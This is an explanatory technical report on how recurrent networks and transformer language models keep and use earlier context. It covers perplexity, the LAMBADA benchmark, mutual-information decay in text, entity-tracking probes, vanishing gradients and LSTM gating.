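# Long-range state in recurrent networks and transformer language models: how earlier context is kept and used

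## What it means to carry context forward

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Many of its correct predictions depend on much earlier text, such as a name from the first page, an instruction at the top of a conversation, or the thing that "it" refers to. Long-range state is whatever the model keeps of that earlier text for use in later predictions. Recurrent networks, the usual choice for language before the transformer arrived in 2017, compress everything read so far into a summary of fixed size. Transformers store an entry for every earlier position and look back at those entries when making a prediction. Many newer models do both.

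Suppose a woman in a story puts a key in a blue box. After several hundred words about a dinner party, her brother moves the key from the box to a drawer. Several hundred more words about a train journey follow, and the text ends with the question "Where is the key?" The answer is the drawer, and only two sentences bear on it. The nearby words about the train don't help, and the sentence about the blue box gives the wrong answer on its own.

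### Predicting the next token

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, illustrate prediction with the unfinished sentence "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", where "blue" or "clear" should get a high probability and "refrigerator" a tiny one. Large language models learn mostly by repeatedly making such predictions on real text. They predict tokens, which are words or parts of words, so a word that never appeared in training can still be split into familiar pieces. Answering a question is a special case of the same task. If a story says that a key is in a drawer, a model that uses this earlier context should put most of its probability on "drawer" after "The key is in the".

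Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts. Take the probability the model gave to a whole test text of N tokens, invert it, and take the Nth root:

perplexity = P(w1 w2 … wN)^(−1/N)

Perplexity behaves like an average number of equally likely next words. A model that gives three colour words equal probability has a perplexity of 3 on any string of those colours. One that gives "red" 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on "red red red red blue", because it gave high probability to four of the five words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and context lowers it. Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple word-counting models on 38 million words of the Wall Street Journal. On fresh text from the same paper, the model that ignored all preceding words had a perplexity of 962, the one that used one preceding word had 170, and the one that used two had 109.

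Perplexity is a poor way to detect the failure in the key story, though. If a model gives "drawer" a probability of 0.01 where a good model gives 0.9, that one error raises perplexity over a thousand-token story by less than half a percent. Jurafsky and Martin warn that better perplexity does not guarantee better performance on a task, and a long story with one question at the end is a clear example.

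The word-counting models are n-gram models, which replace the whole history of a text with its last few words. They must fail on the key story, and the reason has nothing to do with how clever they are. Write two versions of the story, one where the brother puts the key in a drawer and one where he puts it in a coat pocket, and let both end with the same three hundred words. Any model that sees only those three hundred words gets identical input both times. It therefore gives identical output, and it can't favour the right answer in both. More training data changes nothing. (Nor can an n-gram model simply look at more words, because long strings almost never recur. Shakespeare's vocabulary allows about 7 × 10^17 four-word sequences, and his works run to under 900,000 words.)

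Neural networks avoid the counting problem, but they can still lose access to earlier text. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. Once the sentence about the drawer falls outside that window, the model can't use it, just as an n-gram model can't use words outside its fixed span.

*The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) tested this with passages from unpublished novels. It kept a passage only if two people in a row guessed its last word after reading the whole passage, while up to ten others, given only the last sentence and three tries each, all missed it. About one candidate in 25 survived. One ends "Do you honestly think that I would want you to have a", and the missing word, "miscarriage", can be guessed only from earlier talk of losing a baby. None of the language models tested got more than 1% right. The team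 had already removed passages that a set of simpler language models found easy, so the score is little guide to how the tested models would do on ordinary text. Still, some of the models that failed had a memory reaching back past the last sentence, so having such a memory was evidently not enough.

### Two kinds of state

A model's state is whatever it keeps from earlier tokens that can affect its later outputs. The weights, which are numbers set during training, don't count because they stay the same for every text. A model can complete "Marie Curie was a" from its weights, because the fact was in its training data. In the philosophical paper *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) class this as static understanding of the state of the world, and contrast it with dynamic understanding, where the model updates an internal picture as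 things change. The key story needs the dynamic kind, since training could not have stored where this particular key went.

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and computes each new state from the previous state and the current token. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, point out that this puts no fixed limit on how far back the state can reach, so in principle it can hold information from the first word. But the state takes the same amount of memory after ten words as after ten thousand. The network has to keep or drop each item as it arrives, before any question has shown which items matter. In the key story, the state must keep some trace of "key, blue box" through the dinner party and then replace it with "key, drawer".

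A transformer makes that choice later. For each token, it saves two lists of numbers, called a key (unrelated to the key in the story) and a value, in a key-value cache. When a new token comes in, an operation called attention scores the stored keys for relevance and mixes the corresponding values into the model's processing of that token. New entries don't replace old ones, so the entries for "blue box" and "drawer" are both in the cache when the question arrives, and the model has to pick the right one.

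There is a good argument for calling both a recurrent network's hidden state and a transformer's cache "state". *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) describes a recurrent network whose state is a table with g(t) rows after t tokens. If g(t) = 1, this is the classical recurrent network, and if g(t) = t, it is a transformer. Capping g(t) at a constant by discarding rows gives the transformer a fixed-size state too. *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers*, a 2025 essay from Goomba Lab, a research group that builds recurrent models, compares the transformer to a database and the recurrent model to a brain. The analogy, which the essay calls a bit superficial, does predict each model's characteristic failure: a recurrent model can't read a phone book once and recite it, and a transformer has to stop when its cache is full.

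### The claim, and what "understanding" means in it

The idea that understanding needs persistent context is older than the transformer. In *Understanding LSTM Networks*, a tutorial on recurrent networks, Olah (2015) wrote "Your thoughts have persistence" and called the lack of persistence a major shortcoming of traditional neural networks. In his example, a text begins "I grew up in France" and much later reaches "I speak fluent". The recent words suggest that the name of a language comes next, but only the distant ones identify it as French. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, go further and argue that tracking the world as it changes is essential to understanding language, however a model does it.

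For this report, a model understands a passage if it predicts, answers or acts as the earlier context requires. This operational definition is more useful because broader arguments about "understanding" can be impossible to settle by experiment. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) take a similar approach in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*. They wrote short stories in which objects move between places, then asked where one object had ended up. In some tests, instead of having the model answer a question, they compared the probabilities it gave to the right continuation and a wrong one.

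Forty-eight people read the same stories, with 40 seconds for each. They got 75.3% right when they typed the place and 79.3% when they chose from options. With typed answers, accuracy fell from 87.2% for one object in one place to 65.0% for three objects moving among three places. These results suggest that understanding a story doesn't require perfect accuracy. Two models with about 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights) scored close to perfect throughout.

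A model can satisfy the operational sense by accident. Keys often end up in drawers, so it could answer "drawer" from general knowledge without using the story. The deflationary view of language models, as Beckmann and Queloz describe it, would predict roughly this, because it holds that the models match surface statistics of word sequences and grasp nothing behind them. Drożdż and Heilbron guarded against this by substituting invented words and absurd objects, and the models' accuracy held up. The coat-pocket version of the key story serves the same purpose. If the answer changes correctly when that one sentence changes, the model is using the sentence.

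This does not settle whether understanding requires anything more. Beckmann and Queloz think it does, and that a right answer is not enough without connections inside the model that tie facts together.

### Persistence, access and use

On a weak reading, "no understanding without persistent context" is close to a tautology, because if the right answer depends on a sentence six hundred words back, something from that sentence has to reach the answer. On a strong reading, the model must also maintain a running interpretation of the text and revise it as each event comes in. The strong reading could easily be false. It helps to break the claim into three conditions that can fail separately.

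*Persistence* means that the information survives. In the drawer and coat-pocket example, the model's state must still differ between the two versions when the question arrives. If the two states are identical, no later computation can recover the difference.

*Access* means that the part of the model that needs the information can reach it. A transformer can fail at this even with every word in its window. It passes each token up through a stack of layers, and a layer can use only what lower layers have computed for earlier tokens. Mozer and colleagues discuss a story in which Fred takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Lepori and colleagues had found that in Gemma2-9B, "bank" was still ambiguous in the shallow layers and became a river bank only deep in the stack. The shallow layers processing later words therefore could not use that interpretation. In 2025,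 Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same story, recommended footwear for a river bank but then, when asked, answered that Fred would very likely find a cash machine there. Mozer and colleagues report that newer models make this mistake much less often, but they still see the mistake as evidence of a limit of the architecture.

*Use* means that the information affects the output. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3, in its "thinking" mode, to pick a number between 1 and 100 and respond to guesses with "higher", "lower" or "you got it". The model chose 42 in its written reasoning, but when the user guessed 42, it answered "lower". By their account, the number was in the model's input when it answered. This single transcript shows that the failure happens, but not how often.

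A wrong answer alone doesn't show which condition failed. In *BABILong*, Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues (2024) scattered sentences such as "Mary travelled to the hallway" through the text of whole books and asked where Mary, or the milk she was carrying, was. They concluded that popular models of the time effectively used only 10–20% of their context. A transformer with the whole book in its window meets the persistence condition, but its scores don't distinguish a failure of access from a failure of use. To tell them apart, researchers have to examine the model's internal activity. They can train a probe, a small classifier, to read a given fact from that activity. If the probe succeeds, the fact is present, but the model may not rely on it. To test whether it does, researchers have to alter the activity and see whether the output changes to match.

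### The reader who still has the book

A person with the book open can answer the question about the key without having remembered anything. They can flip back to the last sentence that mentions the key and read "drawer". A transformer with the text in its cache is in much the same position, so why should it carry an interpretation forward at all?

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on texts about seven boxes whose contents change as objects are added, removed and moved. The researchers trained probes on the last token before the answer. In CodeLlama-13B, probes for whether an object was in the box under question reached nearly 90% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Probes for where every object was stayed under 30%, compared with about 12% for guessing. The model seems to have kept no running inventory and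 to have gathered the facts about one box, all at once, when the question made clear which box mattered. Probes can miss information stored in a more tangled form, so an inventory might exist somewhere they couldn't read. But the researchers also checked the tokens just after each change and found no updated contents there.

Re-reading helps recurrent models too. In *Just read twice*, Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024) note that a model has to keep every fact in a document if the question comes afterwards, but only one if the question comes first. They repeated the document and the question, so that the model had already processed the question when it reached the document again. This raised accuracy by 11 points on average across 16 recurrent models and six tasks.

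The objection seriously weakens the strong reading of the claim, but the weak reading still holds because re-reading requires the text to persist somewhere. The cache that a transformer looks back through is state by the definition above, and in Arora and colleagues' experiment someone had to keep the document to present it twice. Re-reading removes the need to extract information from the text in advance, so the model must find and use it when the question arrives.

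How well looking back works probably depends on the story. In the original, one sentence names both the key and the drawer, and finding that sentence is enough. Suppose instead that the brother puts the key wherever the umbrella is, and that the umbrella has already moved twice. No sentence then gives the drawer as the key's location. The reader has to work through the moves in order, either while reading or after the question comes, and a single look back for "key" is not enough.

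## How far back the useful information in a text lies

Earlier text is useful to a language model only if it contains something that improves the next prediction. Rae and Razavi (2020) recall in *Do Transformers Need Deep Long-Range Memory?* that, before transformers, the trouble LSTMs had with long contexts led many researchers to wonder whether ordinary text has any useful long-range signal. (An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, is a recurrent network with learned gates that control what its state keeps.) A poor score can't settle that question, because the model could have missed the signal or there could have been none. Some researchers therefore measured the text directly.

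### Mutual information at a distance

Mutual information is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one symbol reduces uncertainty about another. A fair coin toss holds one bit of uncertainty. To measure it between positions a fixed distance apart, count how often each pair of symbols (a, b) occurs there and compare that with the rate you'd expect if the positions were unrelated:

I(X, Y) = Σ P(a, b) log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

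If the symbols at the two positions are independent, every ratio is 1 and the sum is zero. If the first symbol is a fair coin toss and the second always copies it, the sum is one bit.

Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, computed the mutual information between characters at different distances in English Wikipedia, English magazine articles and a body of French text. In all three, it fell roughly as a power law, in proportion to d^(−k) for distance d and some constant k. Under a power law, doubling the distance divides the information by the same factor whether you go from 10 characters to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

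A simple Markov process, where each symbol depends only on the one before it, loses information much faster. In a string of heads and tails where each symbol repeats the previous one with probability 0.9, neighbours share about 0.53 bits of mutual information. Two symbols d steps apart match with probability (1 + 0.8^d)/2, so they share 0.0083 bits at distance 10 and 0.0001 at distance 20.

Lin and Tegmark prove that this exponential decay is general. If the matrix M holds the probabilities of moving from each symbol to the next, M^d gives the probabilities d steps ahead. The largest eigenvalue of M is 1, and it corresponds to the long-run frequencies of the symbols, which don't depend on the starting symbol. If the process can get from any symbol to any other and doesn't run in a fixed cycle, every other eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size. The starting symbol's influence therefore shrinks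 like λ₂^d, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue in size (0.8 in the coin example), and mutual information shrinks like the square of that. The result also covers processes with a hidden state that takes finitely many values, since two symbols can't share more information than the hidden states that produced them.

N-gram models are Markov processes over the last few words, so they cannot use information that lies further back. An n-gram model over characters would need more than 26^100 parameters to close a parenthesis that opened 100 characters earlier.

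The proof constrains recurrent networks less. It applies at distances much longer than the distance over which the process forgets, so a network that forgets slowly enough can follow a power law over any range that anyone measures. Lin and Tegmark trained a three-layer LSTM on 100 megabytes of Wikipedia and had it generate a megabyte of text. Mutual information in the output followed a rough power law with about the right slope, though clearly too low at long distances. A Markov model over pairs of characters, with about a thousand times as many parameters, captured less than a fifth as much mutual information as the LSTM at distances beyond about five characters.

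Lin and Tegmark suggest that the power law comes from the nested structure of language. If text grows like a tree in which each symbol branches into q others, two symbols at distance d have a common ancestor about log_q d generations up. Information that decays exponentially along the branches then decays only as a power of d along the text. *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures* (2025) tests this explanation on syntactic trees. Mutual information between parts of speech followed a power law along the text, but it also followed one along the branches, where the explanation requires exponential decay. The slow decay along the text is well supported, but this result casts some doubt on the tree explanation.

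It is also unclear how much of the slow decay is related to meaning. Lin and Tegmark noticed that poems seemed to dominate the long-range information in their French sample, and HTML-like markup in their Wikipedia sample.

Measuring the information shared by pairs of symbols can also miss dependence. If two coins are tossed and a third symbol records whether they matched, that symbol shares no information with either coin alone but a full bit with the two together. Similarly, in the story in which the key goes wherever the umbrella is, the answer depends on a combination of sentences. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L2M*, therefore measured the information that the first half of a passage gives about the second half. Their estimate compares the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigns to the second half with and without the first. In pre-1919 books and in Wikipedia, the shared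 information grew as a power of the passage's length across thousands of tokens. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model's state must also grow to capture this information.

### How the entropy of English falls as context grows

Entropy here is the uncertainty about the next character that remains after seeing the preceding N characters. Claude Shannon estimated it in 1951 by having people guess the next letter of a text, and thought it levelled off once N reached about 100. Wolfgang Hilberg later argued that Shannon's data fitted a continuing decline in proportion to 1/√N.

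Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the prediction game with four transformers in place of people. They measured code length, the average of −log P for whatever came next, which sets an upper limit on the entropy. On web pages, the code length was still falling when the context reached about 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens, with no sign of a plateau. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four models agreed almost perfectly. Poems were harder to predict, and their code length did seem to level off. Counting character pairs directly, without a language model, also showed mutual information between characters thousands of positions apart. In web text, this information fell as a power law with an exponent of only about 0.12, so a tenfold increase in distance removed about a quarter of it.

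These curves don't show what the extra context contributes. As the context grew, a rising share of tokens became almost certain while the rest became slightly easier to predict, and the two effects contributed about equally to the fall. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) proposes a theory in which the slow decline comes mostly from shrinking uncertainty about the text's own grammar as more of the text comes in. If that is right, another thousand characters could help even if no particular earlier fact mattered. The theory matches the curve at long contexts, but this is weak support because versions with quite different constants match it too. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that entropy estimates converge extremely slowly, so it is unclear whether the trend is the true long-run behaviour or an effect of limited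 length.

Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, separated the effect of word order from the effect of vocabulary. He took a 30-token stretch from the middle of each of 449 documents and gave a model increasing amounts of the preceding text, up to 1,024 tokens, once in its original order and once with the tokens scrambled. The scrambled text still reveals the topic, so any extra benefit from the original comes from word order.

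That benefit, per added token, fell roughly as 1/d in ten collections of text and speech in seven languages. Adding up 1/d from 10 to 100 gives the same total as adding it up from 100 to 1,000, so the nine hundred tokens in the farther band together contribute about as much as the ninety in the nearer one. The equality is only approximate. When Barenholtz measured the benefit in log-probability instead of perplexity, the exponent rose from 1.04 to 1.18, and at that value each tenfold band adds about a third less than the one before.

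Sentence order mattered mainly within the last 100 tokens, and beyond that the benefit of earlier text came from what individual sentences contained. When Barenholtz deleted earlier sentences one at a time, about 90% of deletions close to the target made prediction worse, compared with 55–60% of those more than 500 tokens away. The second figure is not far above the 50% expected if deletions had only random effects, so a typical distant sentence helps prediction very little.

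Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, tested contexts of up to 64,000 tokens on six whole books. Increasing the context from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens raised the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 9–11%, depending on the model. Very distant text therefore contains useful information, but 32 times as much context improves prediction only modestly on average.

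### LAMBADA

A small average gain could come from a slight improvement everywhere or from a few words that depend entirely on distant text. LAMBADA, a test by Paperno and colleagues, isolates such words by using passages whose last word people can guess from the whole passage but not from the last sentence. In one passage, Julia tells a man that she has already focused on her friend and that he only has to click the shutter. In the last sentence, he nods, throws away his cigarette and takes the "camera", the word to be guessed. From that sentence alone, the word could be almost anything a person can pick up.

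The passages come from 5,325 novels. A computer filter first discarded every passage in which any of four simple language models assigned the right word a probability of 0.00175 or more. A first reader then tried to guess the word in over 200,000 of the remaining passages and failed in about 85% of them. After further checks by a second reader and by readers who saw only the last sentence, 10,022 passages remained, averaging 75 tokens.

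Paperno and colleagues trained their models on 203 million words from other novels in the collection. They also tested them on a control set of 5,000 unfiltered passages. The table compares their results with those of GPT-2, a transformer. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 on eight million web pages and tested it on LAMBADA without further training.

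| Method | LAMBADA accuracy | Control accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random capitalised word from the passage | 7.3% | 0% |
| N-gram model | 0.1% | 19.1% |
| Simple recurrent network | 0% | 15.4% |
| LSTM | 0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 45.99% | not tested |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 63.24% | not tested |

The LSTM was the best of the 2016 models on ordinary passages, so careless training doesn't explain its score of zero on LAMBADA. The computer filter accounts for part of it, but an n-gram model with a cache, which uses words that have already occurred in the passage, had a perplexity of 768 against the LSTM's 5,357. The passages evidently contained helpful clues that the LSTM didn't use.

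In tests by Radford and colleagues, the largest GPT-2 correctly predicted the last word of 52.66% of passages in the LAMBADA benchmark. Most of its wrong answers could continue the sentence but not end it, and barring very common words such as "the" raised the score to 63.24%. The best earlier scores were 19% for a system that could choose any word and 59.23% for one limited to words in the passage. Rae and Razavi put human accuracy above 70%.

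GPT-2 had far more training text and parameters than the 2016 models, so its lead doesn't show what attention contributes on its own. The comparison between GPT-2's own sizes is easier to interpret. The passages fit easily inside the 1,024-token window, so the small and large models had the same clues in their caches, and the 17-point gap between them comes from how each used those clues.

### Why an average hides these words

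LAMBADA was hard to build because words that can be predicted only with context from before the last sentence are uncommon. *Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much context a model needs to predict a token. The study took tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently from the full text, hid all but the last 32 tokens of context, and then restored more until the model was again correct and confident. In documents of up to 7,000 tokens, 75–80% of these predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens.

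That figure probably overstates how well short context works, because the method leaves out every token the model got wrong with the full text. The 96-token limit for "short" is also long enough to hold an average LAMBADA passage, so a token counted as local can still depend on something several sentences back.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, looked for tokens that depend strongly on distant text. For each token in a set of US government reports, they compared a model's log-probability given the full text with its log-probability given only a short stretch before the token. Fewer than 10% of tokens gained more than 2, which means that the full text made them over seven times as probable. This is compatible with Hu and colleagues' finding that doubling the context from 2,000 tokens made more than half of all tokens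 more probable. The doubling also made about 44% less probable, so most of the changes are small.

In the key story, one bad error barely moved perplexity. Even a large number of such errors can be offset by better predictions on other tokens. Suppose 5% of the tokens in a report depend on distant text, and model A gives each of them a probability of 0.5 while model B gives each 0.05. Model B can still match A's perplexity by giving each of the other 95% of tokens a probability about 13% higher than A does, even though A is much better at predicting the names and figures that depend on distant text.

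In one test by Fang and colleagues, a model has to report the number stored on a particular line of a long list. Perplexity on the number closely tracked whether the model got it right, but perplexity on the words leading up to the number, which follow from the question, had almost no relation to accuracy.

LongPPL is a measure that counts only tokens that are much easier to predict with the full text and reasonably predictable once it is available. The second condition removes words that would be hard to guess in any case. LongPPL's correlation with scores on a set of long-document tasks was −0.96, while ordinary perplexity had almost no correlation with them. A reference model picks the tokens, so LongPPL misses any dependence that model can't use. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) applies the measure to models that combine attention with cheaper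 mechanisms, but skips documents with fewer than ten selected tokens because the results became unstable.

### Names, references and earlier decisions

In LAMBADA, 48% of the missing words are proper nouns and 37% are common nouns. The missing word has already appeared in more than 80% of the passages, compared with under 15% of passages before the human selection. In one passage, three people discuss a craftsman, and the text ends with the remark "Polish, to boot", then "said" and a blank. The missing word is "Gabriel", but any name would be grammatical there, so the model has to work out whose turn it is to speak.

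Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern in whole books. Nouns and adjectives gained most from distant text, while grammatical words such as prepositions gained little. The first token of a word usually gained more than the rest, since the beginning of a name makes its ending largely predictable. Tokens that need distant context therefore often identify a person, an object or a quantity. For example, if the first page of a contract sets a price, nearby words are enough to predict most of a later sentence about payment, but not the figure.

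Counting hard-to-predict tokens also understates how much of a text depends on earlier text. In "she put it back", a model can predict "it" from the nearby words, but which object "it" means may depend on a sentence several pages earlier. Losing this information doesn't raise the model's perplexity at that word. The mistake shows up only when a later word, or the answer to a question, depends on what she put back.

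## How a recurrent network learns to carry information forward

A recurrent network has to learn from its own prediction errors what to keep in its state, such as a particular name or figure. In the story about the key, the error comes at the answer, several hundred words after the sentence about the drawer. The error signal has to travel back across those words to change how the network processes such sentences.

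### One step, and then many

The simplest recurrent network keeps a list of numbers h, its hidden state, and updates it at every token:

h(t) = tanh(W h(t−1) + U x(t) + b)

The list of numbers x(t) represents the current token. The network multiplies x(t) by a matrix U and the previous state by a matrix W, then adds the two results and a constant list b. It applies tanh to each number in the sum, which squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1, and the result is the new state h(t). The network then multiplies h(t) by another matrix to get a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. The matrices and b are the network's weights, and they are the same at every step.

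A simple recurrent network might have a single number as its state, with W = 0.9, U = 1 and b = 0. If the first input is 1 and every later input is 0, the state is 0.76, 0.60, 0.49 and 0.41 over the first four steps and keeps shrinking towards zero. The later states depend on the first input only because each state is used to compute the next.

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This requires the gradient for each weight, which is how much the loss would change per small change in that weight. A change to W alters the state at every step, and each altered state alters all the later ones. Backpropagation through time therefore treats the network as a very deep one, with a layer for every token and the same weights in every layer. It runs forward through the text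 and stores all the states, then runs backward from the loss and computes the gradient for the state at each step.

Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the gradient of the loss at step t as a sum over every earlier step k:

∂L(t)/∂W = Σ [∂L(t)/∂h(t)] · [∂h(t)/∂h(k)] · [∂h(k)/∂W]

Read from right to left, each term shows how a small change to W at step k changes the state at step k, which changes the state at step t, which changes the loss. If the network reads at step k that the brother put the key in a drawer, and has to answer the question about the key at step t, then term k is the part of the gradient that can teach the network to store the new location.

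### One factor per step

The state at step k affects the state at step t only through all the states in between, so the middle part of each term is a product:

∂h(t)/∂h(k) = J(t) · J(t−1) · … · J(k+1)

Each J(i) = ∂h(i)/∂h(i−1) measures how a small change in one state affects the next. In the one-number network, J(i) is W times the slope of tanh at that point. A gap of 100 tokens multiplies the learning signal by 100 such factors.

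| Factor per step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 10^−46 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.01 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 21,000 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 14,000 | 10^41 |

Researchers call the shrinking case the vanishing gradient and the growing case the exploding gradient. In a real network each factor is a matrix, which can shrink a signal in some directions and stretch it in others. Pascanu and colleagues prove that the product vanishes exponentially if W stretches every vector by a factor of less than 1/γ, where γ is the steepest slope of the squashing function. That slope is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped function with outputs between 0 and 1. The product can explode only if W stretches some vector by a factor of more than 1/γ.

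Sepp Hochreiter analysed this decay in his 1991 diploma thesis. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, summarise his analysis and explain why two obvious remedies fail. Raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, enlarges the long-range and short-range parts of the gradient equally, so the short-range parts still dominate. Using larger weights pushes sigmoid units towards the flat ends of their curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight rises.

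Training continues when the gradient vanishes over long spans, because the total gradient still contains large terms from nearby steps. The network looks as if it is learning normally, but its weights are changing to suit short dependencies.

An exploding gradient is easier to notice and fix. In a one-number network without tanh or inputs, h(50) = h(0) · w^50. With h(0) = 0.5, the slope of h(50) with respect to w is about 0.14 at w = 0.9 and about 2,700 at w = 1.1. One update with such a large gradient can move the weights far from any good solution. Pascanu and colleagues' remedy, gradient clipping, scales the gradient down whenever its length exceeds a threshold, without changing its direction. A penalty that keeps W small also prevents explosions, but it makes everything the network stores decay exponentially.

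Vanishing gradients have no remedy comparable to clipping because a tiny gradient is ambiguous. The lecture notes *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) point out that such a gradient can mean either that the output doesn't depend on the distant token or that the network's current weights fail to carry the dependence.

A faint learning signal might still be usable if enough training examples averaged out the noise, and Livi (2025), in *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, works out how many that would take. In his theory, the number of sequences needed to detect a dependency at distance d grows as f(d)^(−κ), where f(d) is the strength of the signal at that distance. The exponent κ is 2 for well-behaved noise and larger when extreme values are common. If the signal shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step, every ten extra steps multiply the data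 needed by about 8 when κ is 2, and by about 24 when κ is 3. Adding data therefore increases the distance the network can learn very slowly, and Livi concludes that using an architecture whose signal decays more slowly helps far more.

### Why robust storage is hard to learn

Setting every factor to exactly 1 would solve the problem, but a network that stores something reliably tends to push its factors below 1. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, studied this with a single tanh unit that feeds back into itself with a weight w greater than 1:

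a(t) = w · tanh(a(t−1)) + input(t)

Left alone, this unit settles at one of two values, one positive and one negative, and stays there. Its sign can store one bit, such as whether the key is in the box or the drawer. Small irrelevant inputs nudge the value, but it drifts back. A larger w makes the storage more robust, and it also makes the learning signal vanish faster:

| Weight w | Inputs the stored sign always withstands | Factor per step at the stored value | Signal left after 20 steps |
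|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | below 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.00007 |
| 2 | below 0.53 | 0.17 | 3 × 10^−16 |

The drift back to the stored value removes both the disturbance from an irrelevant input and the effect of a slightly different state twenty steps earlier. Gradient descent depends on how much small changes in earlier states would have changed later results, and here they would have changed almost nothing. Bengio and colleagues prove for recurrent networks in general that if the state stays in a region where each update shrinks differences, the derivative of the current state with respect to an early one goes to zero as the number of steps between them grows. Outside such a region, differences grow, and irrelevant input can flip the stored bit.

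The experiment tested gradient descent on an easy version of the problem. The unit received three inputs that training could adjust directly, then random noise for the rest of the sequence, and its final value had to have the right sign. Even on 20-step sequences, training rarely succeeded when the noise was strong or w started small. Success became very rare as the sequences grew longer.

Bengio and colleagues also describe a problem in larger networks. Suppose part A must detect an important event and part B must store A's output until the end of the text. Until B can store anything, A's output has almost no effect on the final answer, so A gets almost no learning signal. Once B can store that output robustly, the signal reaches B but vanishes on the way back to A. In the key story, A would be the part that recognises that the brother has moved the key.

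The proof covers networks that store information in self-correcting states, like the two values of the tanh unit, and it doesn't rule out long-range learning even in those networks. Simulated annealing, which searches by making random changes and needs no gradient, did well on all three test problems but took about ten times as long to train as the other methods. Training on short sequences first also helped a great deal when the task had short versions.

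Hochreiter explains in *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* that a network whose updates bring nearby states closer together resists noise but steadily loses information about its starting state. An update that preserves volume in state space, such as copying a number unchanged, loses none of this information.

### The LSTM

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built the LSTM around a unit that copies its old value and adds new input to it. They called it the constant error carousel because a learning signal can go round it any number of times without shrinking. But nothing pulls the unit back to a stored value after new input changes it, so irrelevant input stays in it too. A fixed input weight can't let in the sentence about the key while keeping out the dinner party, and a fixed output weight can't supply the key's location at the question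 while keeping it from disturbing other predictions.

Gates solve both conflicts. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each token and multiplies into whatever passes through. The 1997 LSTM had an input gate and an output gate, and in 1999 Felix Gers, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added a forget gate. The version in general use is:

forget gate: f(t) = σ(W_f h(t−1) + U_f x(t) + b_f)

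input gate: i(t) = σ(W_i h(t−1) + U_i x(t) + b_i)

output gate: o(t) = σ(W_o h(t−1) + U_o x(t) + b_o)

candidate: c̃(t) = tanh(W_c h(t−1) + U_c x(t) + b_c)

cell: c(t) = f(t) ⊙ c(t−1) + i(t) ⊙ c̃(t)

hidden state: h(t) = o(t) ⊙ tanh(c(t))

Here σ is the logistic sigmoid, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The cell c holds information over long stretches, and the network uses the hidden state h to make predictions and compute the next gates.

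Suppose one entry of the cell records where the key is, with 1 for the blue box and −1 for the drawer, though a trained network may well spread this over many entries. When the woman puts the key in the box, the input gate opens and the entry becomes roughly 1. During the dinner party, the input gate stays near 0 and the forget gate near 1, so the network copies the entry from token to token. When the brother moves the key, the forget gate drops to near 0, which clears the old value, and the input gate lets in −1. If the forget gate had stayed at 1, the entry would have become 1 + (−1) = 0, which stands for neither place. The 1997 network had no forget gate, so it would have had to add −2. During the train journey, the output gate can stay shut so that the key doesn't affect predictions about trains. The gate opens at the question, and "drawer" becomes probable.

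Following the direct path through the cell, with the gates held fixed, the effect of one cell value on the next is just the forget gate:

∂c(t)/∂c(t−1) = f(t)

Along the direct path through an LSTM's cell state, the stored value and its gradient both shrink over a gap by the product of the forget gates. As long as the LSTM keeps a value this way, it can also learn from it. The tanh unit, by contrast, can hold its bit indefinitely while its gradient vanishes. In an LSTM, c(t−1) also influences c(t) through the hidden state and the gates, and gradients along those routes can still vanish or explode.

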